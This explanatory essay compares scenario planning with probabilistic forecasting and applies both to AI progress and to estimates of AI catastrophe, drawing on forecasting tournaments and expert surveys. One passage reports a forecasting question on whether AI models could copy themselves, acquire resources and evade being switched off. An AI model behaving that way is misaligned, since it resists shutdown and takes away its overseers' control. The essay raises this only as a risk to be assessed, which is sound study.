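# Strategic foresight and quantitative forecasting of AI risk

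## How do strategic foresight and probabilistic forecasting differ?

Strategic foresight helps people plan for several possible futures instead of predicting one. It mainly produces scenarios, which are internally consistent accounts of how events could go, normally without probabilities attached. Probabilistic forecasting assigns a probability to an event defined precisely enough for someone to check later, such as a 70% chance that it happens by a given date. Governments, companies and researchers apply both to artificial intelligence, where they must decide on safety rules and budgets years before they know how capable the systems will be or who will control them.

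### How foresight works

The business form of scenario planning developed at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell as a reaction against forecasts. From 1965, Shell used a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. In *Scenarios*, Pierre Wack (1985) describes how the company's own long-range studies undermined this system by pointing to a coming oil market that producers would control. Wack, then at Shell's French subsidiary, borrowed the scenario approach of the American strategist Herman Kahn and tried it on French energy. His four scenarios combined plentiful or scarce natural gas with a liberalised or unchanged French oil market. They were not much use because combining obvious uncertainties led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. Wack made more progress by asking which parts of the future were already determined, as heavy rain on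 the upper Ganges determines what will happen downstream within days, and which were still uncertain.

Shell recommended scenarios to the whole group in 1973, the year of the Arab oil embargo, and the method's reputation dates from that crisis. Wack's article credits the method with preparing managers for the crisis, though not for its timing. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the scenario archives in Oxford, treats part of this story as myth-making by Wack and a disciple. It argues that Shell also used scenarios to answer OPEC and the Club of Rome, both of which described oil as a limited resource.

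The foresight procedure is now fairly standard. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), begins with a scoping question that sets the subject, the time horizon and the decisions at stake. A team that asks about the future of the car will miss developments it would have found by asking about mobility. The next step is horizon scanning, the organised search for weak signals and emerging issues. Each scanner writes up one development a week and explains why it might matter, so ten people produce sixty notes in six weeks.

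A weak signal is an early, ambiguous sign of a change that may later matter. The management theorist Igor Ansoff developed the idea in response to the same oil crisis. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, Ansoff (1975) pointed out that most of the firms caught out in the 1970s had modern forecasting systems, even though commentators had blamed earlier surprises on the lack of them. His remedy was wider attention rather than better prediction. He described knowledge of a change as growing through five levels, from a sense that something is coming to knowledge of concrete outcomes, and a firm that waits for the fifth level may have no time left to act.

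The concept of a weak signal remains loosely defined. A review by van Veen and Ortt (2021), *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding*, found 68 descriptions of it and proposed defining weakness as distance from the observer's frame of reference. By this definition, the same fact can be a strong signal to an engineer and a weak one to a minister. Their example is Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, who dismissed the iPhone at its launch in 2007 as too expensive and inconvenient, unaware of the subscription model that would make it popular.

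After the scans, the team lists the forces driving change and charts each by its importance and how certain its outcome is. Important forces with fairly certain outcomes need action now, while the important but uncertain ones, called "critical uncertainties", go into the scenarios. In the common version, the team picks two critical uncertainties that are independent of each other, draws them as crossed axes and writes a story for each quarter of the grid, generally set at least ten to twenty years ahead.

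Each scenario has to be plausible, meaning that it could happen, whatever its likelihood. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, describes a good scenario in the Oxford school of scenario planning as "plausible, not probable". The paper advises planners to start from the "ghost scenario", the unspoken future that an organisation's present strategy assumes, and to build scenarios that contradict it. When the British insurer Unum did this in 2025, its executives had assumed that AI would disrupt employment moderately, so the planners wrote scenarios for 2040 that differed in whether AI mainly displaced jobs or created skilled ones, and in how far the government intervened.

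The last step is the stress test, also called wind-tunnelling. Separate groups each take one scenario as given and judge whether each policy option would be robust, redundant or in need of change. Options that work in every scenario go ahead, while those that work in only some become contingency plans.

### How forecasting works

The forecasting tradition owes most to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In the 1980s, he noticed that eminent cold war analysts disagreed about fundamentals (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He collected checkable predictions from experts, waited for the outcomes, and reported in 2005 that the experts had barely beaten chance.

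American intelligence agencies then paid for a larger test through their research arm, IARPA. Between 2011 and 2015, it funded five university groups to predict hundreds of outcomes like those its analysts face, from naval clashes in the South China Sea to bond yields, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*. Tetlock's group, the Good Judgment Project, relied on volunteers and won. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) credit training in probability, work in teams, and "tracking", which meant grouping together the top 2% of forecasters, known as superforecasters. If the superforecasters had only been lucky, their results would have fallen back towards the average the next year. Mellers (2015) reports in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving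 probabilistic predictions* that this did not happen in either of two consecutive years.

A forecast starts with a question whose answer can be checked against what happens. The question needs a deadline and resolution criteria, which are the rules for deciding whether the answer is yes. *Compromising improves forecasting* reproduces one of IARPA's early questions, which asked whether Joseph Kabila would still be president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo at the end of January 2012. "What will happen in Congo?" would be unsuitable because nobody could score the answers.

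The forecaster then looks for a base rate, which is how often such an event has happened in a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. The forecaster adjusts that rate for whatever is unusual about the present case, and adjusts it again as news arrives. Combining many people's estimates, most simply by averaging them, also helps because individual errors partly cancel out. These habits can be taught to some extent. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of the research, cites a study in which untrained forecasters were 36% more accurate than random guessing and those with an hour's training were 41% more accurate. Regional specialists did no better than other professionals on questions about their own regions.

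The last step, scoring, sets probabilistic forecasting apart from strategic foresight. The usual measure is the Brier score, which for yes-or-no questions is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Perfect forecasts score 0, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, because someone who believes b but states p has an expected score of b(1 − b) + (p − b)², which is lowest when p equals b.

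The score on a single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because a 70% forecast allows for the event not happening. Over many questions, one can check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. About seven in ten of the events given 70% should occur. Weather forecasters are well calibrated, and so was the Good Judgment Project, as *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic* notes. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still unhelpful. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, someone who forecasts a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score also rewards giving higher probabilities of rain on the days when it rains than on the days when it doesn't.

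Forecasts now come from several sources. On platforms such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability and revise it, and the site publishes a combined figure. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if the event occurs, and the price serves as the probability. In the experiment that fp21 describes, markets did better at the start of short-term questions and teams did better on longer ones. Expert surveys ask many specialists the same questions, usually once and without feedback. Much of the published work on AI timelines (estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability) consists of such surveys. AI systems now make forecasts too, and Harford reports that on the ForecastBench index the best specialised ones score 68.8 and the typical superforecaster 68.9, although the two answered different questions.

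The Delphi method can be used for either foresight or forecasting. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey developed it at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s to solve a military problem. Experts answer anonymously, a facilitator returns a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and the experts revise their answers, usually for two or three rounds. Anonymity keeps senior or outspoken members from dominating. In the version that OTexts' *The Delphi method* teaches, the experts supply numerical forecasts and the facilitator averages them. In the GO-Science version, the experts list about ten issues each in the first round, choose a top ten in the second, and rank issues by importance in the third, which produces an agenda rather than a prediction. fp21 finds that Delphi improves forecasting accuracy about as much as other group methods, most of which are quicker.

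### One AI question, both ways

Suppose a national regulator wants to prepare for AI systems that grow more capable and may become available to everyone. A foresight team might settle on two critical uncertainties, fast or slow growth in capability and open or restricted access. In the fast and open world, anyone with enough hardware can run systems close to the best, and nobody can recall them after release. In the fast and restricted world, a few companies hold systems far stronger than the public has seen. Slow growth with open access brings many small misuses but leaves defenders time to respond. Slow growth with restricted access looks most like an ordinary regulated industry, and there the regulator's likeliest mistake is building too much. A stress test of three policies might come out like this:

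| Policy option | Fast, open | Fast, restricted | Slow, open | Slow, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | Modify | Robust | Modify | Robust |
| Station inspectors at leading developers | Modify | Robust | Redundant | Modify |
| Strengthen defences against misuse | Robust | Robust | Robust | Robust |

The verdicts are invented, but the reasoning is typical. Defences against misuse are worth having in all four scenarios, so the regulator can start on them without knowing which one will occur.

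A forecaster would narrow the subject to a question such as "By 31 December 2027, will any organisation publish the downloadable weights of a model that matches the December 2026 score of the best closed model on a named benchmark?" (The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model.) Suppose open models caught up this quickly in three of four comparable cases. The base rate is then 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. Next, a government proposes to restrict such releases. The forecaster thinks this proposal is twice as likely if the answer is no, so the odds halve to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. Later, a leading open developer announces a large new model. The forecaster thinks this announcement is 1.5 times as likely if the answer is yes, so the odds rise to 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. Other forecasters give higher or lower probabilities, and the group's average is 70%.

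If the event happens, the Brier score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. (Some publications add up the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles these figures to 0.18 and 0.98.)

Nobody can score the grid this way, because it contains no probabilities to compare with the outcome. It also has no resolution criteria. "Fast" and "open" are the ends of two scales, and the world will probably end up somewhere in between. GO-Science tells its readers to expect parts of different scenarios to come true. One could define the four quarters sharply and give each 25%, but the squared errors would then add up to 0.75 whichever quarter came about, so the score would not measure the quality of the scenarios. If the team replaced the equal shares with the probabilities it actually believed, it would be forecasting.

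### Can an unprecedented event have a probability?

The difference in method reflects an older dispute. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people know the odds or can work them out from many similar cases, from uncertainty, where the case is too unusual for them to do so. Fire insurance deals with risk, but the first AI system able to replace human researchers looks like a case of Knight's uncertainty, since there are no earlier cases from which to estimate the odds.

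Scenario planners mostly agree with Knight. Ramirez and colleagues write that under deep uncertainty, judgements about what is probable "are impossible to make". Wack objected to forecasts on more practical grounds. Managers come to rely on them because they are right most of the time, when tomorrow resembles today, but they fail at major turning points, when managers need them most. In the summer of 1981, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

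Forecasters respond by defining probability differently. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, working separately in the 1920s and 1930s, treated it as a degree of belief, shown by the odds at which a person would bet, so it doesn't require a long run of similar cases. Such estimates are also hard to avoid, because a regulator who spends nothing to guard against a disaster acts as though its probability were low, and leaving the figure unwritten only shields it from criticism. Forecasters have also been well calibrated on hundreds of questions about one-off events, such as whether Kabila would be president in January 2012.

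This refutes the claim that unique events cannot have useful probabilities, but it offers less support for forecasts about AI. Kabila's case had an obvious reference class, presidents who stay in office for a few more months, and *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* reports that IARPA's questions typically resolved within twelve months. Good calibration on such questions is weak evidence of good calibration on events that are decades away and have no recorded precedent.

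Foresight excludes likelihood less strictly in practice than in theory. GO-Science has scanners sort their findings by likelihood and impact, and Wack ruled some outcomes impossible, which amounts to giving them a probability of zero. So the practical disagreement between the two camps is about how precise a judgement of likelihood can be, and whether a decision-maker is better off with an unreliable number or with none.

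### What each method promises a decision-maker

Forecasting is meant to give decision-makers a probability they can use to weigh costs against benefits. If a precaution costs £10 million and would avert a loss of £100 million, it pays on average whenever the loss is more than 10% likely, and a forecast estimates whether the probability is above that threshold. Forecasting is also meant to produce a track record, so that decision-makers can see which forecasters deserve attention. But forecasters may be asked the wrong question, and fp21 warns that policymakers often ignore predictions.

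Foresight is meant to improve preparation, not to predict accurately. Harvard Business Review wrote in 2013 that Shell's kind of scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future". Wack thought scenarios worked when they changed what managers took for granted. The regulator in the example would end up with one policy to start immediately, two to adapt, and a list of developments to watch for. J. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock have proposed combining the two methods by writing forecasting questions whose answers would indicate which scenario is approaching.

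The benefits of forecasting are easier to check than those of foresight. fp21 found robust evidence that trained human forecasters improve accuracy, but little evidence that foresight works, largely because foresight practitioners have shown little interest in testing it. GO-Science concedes that a team will struggle to prove afterwards that its futures work led to a good idea or prevented a bad one.

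## How well have forecasters predicted AI progress, and what can they say about catastrophe?

Forecasters make predictions that can be checked later, and most of them expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Nobody can yet check forecasts of AI catastrophe, and the estimates of the people who have thought hardest about the question differ by a factor of eight or more.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

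From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or specialists in dangers ranging from AI to nuclear war. They forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. FRI wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-range questions was associated with any particular view of long-range risk. It rewarded both accuracy and persuasive written reasons. Outcomes after 2030 would come too late to determine payments, so for those questions FRI used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards participants for predicting each other's forecasts.

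By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* lists the probabilities that each group had given to four AI results that then happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
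| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the Olympiad question is treated as yes-or-no, the forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. But all four misses came from language models improving faster than people expected, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones.

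Participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Superforecasters overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air by a factor of 32, and experts by a factor of 60. The experts tended to predict faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

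Individual participants in the tournament did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The choice of questions somewhat favoured these rules, because many of the 38 concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat trend extrapolation.

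### Did later forecasters correct the error?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions about AI every month. FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that LEAP has over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. The first round took place in mid-2025, so its members had already seen three years of surprises in AI.

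Forecasters still guessed too low. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several forecasts, including his own as a LEAP member, with what had happened by October 2026. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026. Most of the panel predicted lower scores. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the benchmark's maintainers fixed errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, so the later scores and the forecasts may not refer to exactly the same test. But the 40% score came before the revision and already exceeded Todd's forecast, a year early. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd predicted 23% for the end of 2026, again well above the average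 forecast, and models reached 53% by the end of 2025.

Forecasts of revenue were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast for the leading developers' revenue at the end of 2026 is $225 billion, the one forecast he thinks may prove too high.

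In the panel's eighth round, in April and May 2026, FRI asked about the evaluator METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that an AI model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best model's time horizon was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes, a little short of both medians with more than seven months of the year left. Superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group by this round. They expected a time horizon of eight hours by 2028, while experts expected it by 2030.

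Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey that asked people to predict benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecast was also about right for RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, but 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, which tests hacking. So people had enough information to make an accurate forecast, at least about a year ahead, and the LEAP panel's misses on FrontierMath were avoidable.

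Todd traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the shape of the trend. When a score grows by a constant factor, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%. This pattern has to break down near the top, since no score can exceed 100%. He reports that his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes. By his reckoning, the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic about timing, and advances they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen months.

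Todd chose which forecasts to score, and many LEAP questions run to 2030 or beyond, so these results don't settle how accurate the panel is. But most forecasters did not expect large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models under staff direction, separates the moment a capability exists from its use in ordinary products and from its measurable effects on society. American factories, for example, adopted electricity two to four decades before it made them more productive. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about benchmarks and right about the economy, though the no-change rule would also have given the right answer on the economy so far.

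### What AI researchers expected

The group AI Impacts runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that they gave a 10% chance of machines outperforming humans "in every possible task" by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The surveys call this milestone "high-level machine intelligence". A year earlier, 738 researchers had put the 50% date at 2060.

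A 13-year shift in one year suggests that researchers don't hold stable, well-founded estimates. The wording did not cause the shift, since AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to those of earlier rounds. AI Impacts did widen the pool from two publication venues to six, so different respondents may explain part of the shift. ChatGPT also came out between the two surveys.

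The same researchers predicted that "full automation of labor", the point at which every occupation could be automated, would come in 2116, down from 2164 the year before. That is 69 years after they expected machines to outperform people at every task. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the time it takes to deploy a technology. But the question was about when occupations could be automated, which depends on what machines can do, and it is hard to name an occupation that would take another seven decades to become automatable once machines were better at every task in it. More likely, people who think about tasks give different dates from people who think about whole jobs, and neither group has a settled view. Sarma and colleagues note that even with one definition, the framing of the question can change the answer by 10 to 15 years.

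The headline year also depends on the analysts' choices. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a curve to each respondent's three pairs and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024, with over 1,000 researchers, and published the results in September 2026. According to Todd, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd himself had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Expert forecasts varied widely, and some were closer. In a 2025 LEAP survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the most confident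 quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance of such a solution by 2040, and the least confident quarter gave 30% or less.

These surveys lack an agreed test for whether a vague milestone has been met. LEAP avoids this problem by asking its panellists to predict what the panel itself will say when the time comes, but such forecasts are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) at first reported a 23% probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually predicted that 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario as the best description of events, and FRI changed the wording after readers objected, according to a note on its *Introducing LEAP*. A forecaster could be certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose a scenario and still think it has no chance of coming true.

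### Estimates of catastrophe

The 2022 tournament also asked about disaster. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. For all causes together, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. Rose Hadshar, writing with FRI, reports these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

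| AI causes... | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Some of the gap comes from different expectations about timing. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. So superforecasters who have since accepted faster timelines should, by their own reasoning, estimate a risk several times higher than they did in 2022, though still much lower than the experts' estimate.

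FRI had expected the two sides to agree more after debating. Avital Morris, writing with the institute, reports that they disagreed nearly as much about the likelihood of extinction from AI at the end as at the beginning. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence to confirm their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. It notes that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

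More mundane explanations are also possible. In comments on the tournament's announcement, participants described slow written exchanges with teammates they barely knew. Other readers noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting. Concern about AI is common in that movement, so the experts who took part may not be typical of their fields.

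The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) then tried again with 22 people chosen for their disagreement. FRI reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics 0.12%. FRI's research director says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the exercise and came to understand each other's arguments well. They also searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. The best question they found could be expected to close about one percentage point of an initial gap of roughly 25.

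For example, one question asked whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. The sceptics said that a yes would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. But they thought a yes only 1% likely, so on average they expected the answer to change their estimate by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The two groups were surprisingly close on a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, which the sceptics thought 30% likely and the concerned group 40%.

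The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of any long-term risk. The better short-range forecasters therefore don't share a view of the long run that planners could adopt. The result also doesn't support concluding that superforecasters are wrong about extinction because they were wrong about the Olympiad. The participants who did best at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of risk, but Hadshar cautions that superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and talk to each other a lot.

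Even so, when FRI asked participants how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing such risks, or assign 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. A funder might find that agreement more useful than either group's probabilities.

### Why nobody can validate these numbers yet

Sarma and colleagues' main criticism in the RAND report is that nobody has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive, because it hasn't arrived and no forecast of its arrival has resolved. They see no empirical basis for deciding how to weigh AI researchers' knowledge of the subject against superforecasters' skill at forecasting. They cite an analysis of 95 older predictions in which the experts' dates for AI looked no different from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. Prediction markets don't solve the problem, because traders must lock up their money until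 a question resolves and couldn't collect on a correct bet on extinction.

Waiting to see whether humanity survives would not help much either. Suppose someone in 2022 thought the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% were equally likely to be the right probability of extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' figure implies a 99.62% chance of survival and the experts' implies 97%, a ratio of 1.027. If humanity is still here in 2100, that person should raise their probability that the superforecasters were right from 50% to just under 51%.

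Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's Law began as an observation about the pace of chip development, and the semiconductor industry turned it into a shared plan that firms worked to meet. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts of early AGI may likewise bring it closer by attracting money and talent, while pessimistic ones may slow it down. A forecast of catastrophe could instead make the catastrophe less likely by persuading governments to act. If the disaster then never happens, the forecast will look wrong even though it was useful.

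People may also be unable to think in such small numbers. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in ...") rather than as a percentage, their answers fell by six orders of magnitude, according to the discussion of FRI's announcement. An FRI employee replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible. That is plausible, but the effect could be a thousand times weaker and still be much larger than the difference between experts and superforecasters. Karger accepts that nobody yet knows how to elicit very low probabilities reliably.

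### Taleb's objection

Nassim Taleb and his co-authors reject scored tournaments as a way to assess extreme risks, and call the use of superforecasting for this purpose a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers quote the charge in *False Dichotomy Alert* and restate the reasoning behind it. Some quantities, such as deaths in wars and pandemics, have "fat tails", meaning that a few extreme cases account for most of the total harm. A forecaster who is excellent on everyday questions can still miss those cases.

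A hypothetical example shows how a yes-or-no question hides this. Two forecasters each give a 10% chance that an AI accident will kill at least 100 people next year. The first thinks such an accident would kill about 300, so the expected loss is 30 lives. The second agrees, except that they see a 1% chance that such an accident would kill 100 million, which raises the expected loss to about 100,000. Because both gave 10%, they will get the same Brier score whatever happens.

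Tetlock and colleagues answer that superforecasting was never meant for this. The intelligence agencies' tournament asked about events that its designers judged to be 10% to 90% likely, because forecasters can improve on such questions and quickly find out whether they have. They regard their programme and that of Taleb's group as complementary. Better forecasters can distinguish real threats from false ones more often, and policymakers decide how many false alarms to accept. On rough curves based on the tournament data, superforecasters who catch half the real threats also raise an alarm in 16% of the harmless cases, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. Taleb's group wants alarms raised much more readily, but forecasters can't settle that question because it depends on values.

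Tetlock and colleagues reply that Taleb needs probabilities too. He accepts that some warnings of disaster are frivolous, and dismissing one, such as a warning about the Large Hadron Collider, requires judging that the disaster is too improbable to act on. This seems right, but it shows only that decision-makers can't avoid such judgements. Tetlock and colleagues admit that it doesn't show anyone is good at making them. They expect the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and they don't know how quickly. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) similarly call forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing forecasts of existential risk that people can act on.

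Changing the scoring rule would fix one part of the problem. If AI caused extinction by 2030, the superforecasters' 0.0001% and the experts' 0.02% would both get a Brier score of almost exactly 1, although the experts' estimate was 200 times the superforecasters'. Tetlock and colleagues mention the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. It would give the superforecasters −13.8 and the experts −8.5, where 0 is perfect. This rule penalizes a forecaster for treating a real danger as negligible, but only after the event has happened.

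## Do scenarios and weak signals suit technology that changes as fast as AI?

Strategic foresight doesn't depend on predicting AI correctly, so forecasters' habit of guessing too low doesn't count against it. But planners developed its methods for subjects such as oil supply and transport, where little may change during an exercise. Whether the methods suit AI depends on how long an exercise takes, what the planners find plausible, which signals they can see, and how they choose a few scenarios from many.

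### Can an exercise finish before its assumptions expire?

In 2023, GO-Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030 without assigning them probabilities. In one, "Unpredictable advanced AI", developers release highly capable open models that cause serious harm through misuse and accidents. In another, "AI disappoints", systems have improved only somewhat and many businesses struggle to use them.

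The technical half of "AI disappoints" is already out of date, with more than three years to go. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete programming tasks that take a person about 4 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, can complete tasks that take 12 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. These figures come from METR and require success only half the time, so they are longer than its 80% time horizons. The other four scenarios have aged better because they depend on questions that are still open, such as who controls the most capable systems and how many jobs those systems displace.

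The OECD's newer scenarios for 2030 differ in whether AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD considers all four plausible. Planners can prepare for each, but the scenarios give them little help in deciding how to divide spending among them.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built its own set of scenarios, *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, between August 2024 and April 2025. It considered giving the scenarios likelihoods but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think through each future on its own terms. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete at about 3.5 months since 2024, so those tasks became nearly five times longer during the eight months of CFG's work. CFG had already held its main feedback sessions with experts when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that suggested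 the American lead might shrink. CFG wrote a new ending for one scenario but had no time for another structured review. It admits that even one or two months can substantially change the expected path of AI.

Foresight practitioners can reply that a scenario's dates and starting point go out of date sooner than the problems it describes. A story about an arms race between the United States and China is still useful if the race starts two years early. Forecasts go out of date too, although a forecaster can revise a number in a minute. Scenarios also needn't take eight months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, wrote one of the most successful over a weekend in 2021. Most of the delay in CFG's exercise came from consulting experts to expose its authors' blind spots, so planners who work faster will probably have to accept more blind spots.

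### Plausible to whom?

A scenario has to seem plausible to the people who write it, and their sense of what is plausible comes mostly from the past. In a Brookings Institution paper, *The Rise of the Futurists*, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) criticise "futurethink", their term for using fictional scenarios to predict the effects of AI and other new technologies. People tend to find a scenario plausible when it fits what they already believe. They also tend to commit what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy, judging a scenario more likely as it gains detail, although adding an event can never make it more likely.

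Suppose a scenario has five steps. An AI company automates its research, a foreign government steals the resulting model, the company's own government takes it over, the foreign government does the same with its companies, and talks between the two countries fail. If each step has an 80% chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A sixth step at 80% would bring it down to 26%. Readers may not notice the chance falling, because each step follows so naturally from the last.

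Vivid stories can also distort policy. Montgomery and Nelson cite a finding that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, though such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for surprise attacks encouraged governments to keep weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made accidental war more likely. Bill Clinton increased spending on biodefence after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible premise.

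Their remedy is a "minimal rewrite of the future" that avoids heroic assumptions, such as the arrival of machine learning approaches that don't yet exist. This would have been bad advice in 2020. A planner who applied it strictly would have thrown out any scenario that included reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. These models appeared in 2024, and much faster progress followed.

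For its fastest scenario, "Take-off", CFG assumed a score of 1.21 at the end of 2025 on RE-Bench, the test of AI research skills. That was also the median forecast on Metaculus, so forecasters saw about an even chance that AI would score higher than in CFG's fastest scenario. CFG says that its figures are illustrations, not predictions, but a set of scenarios should still extend well beyond the median forecast.

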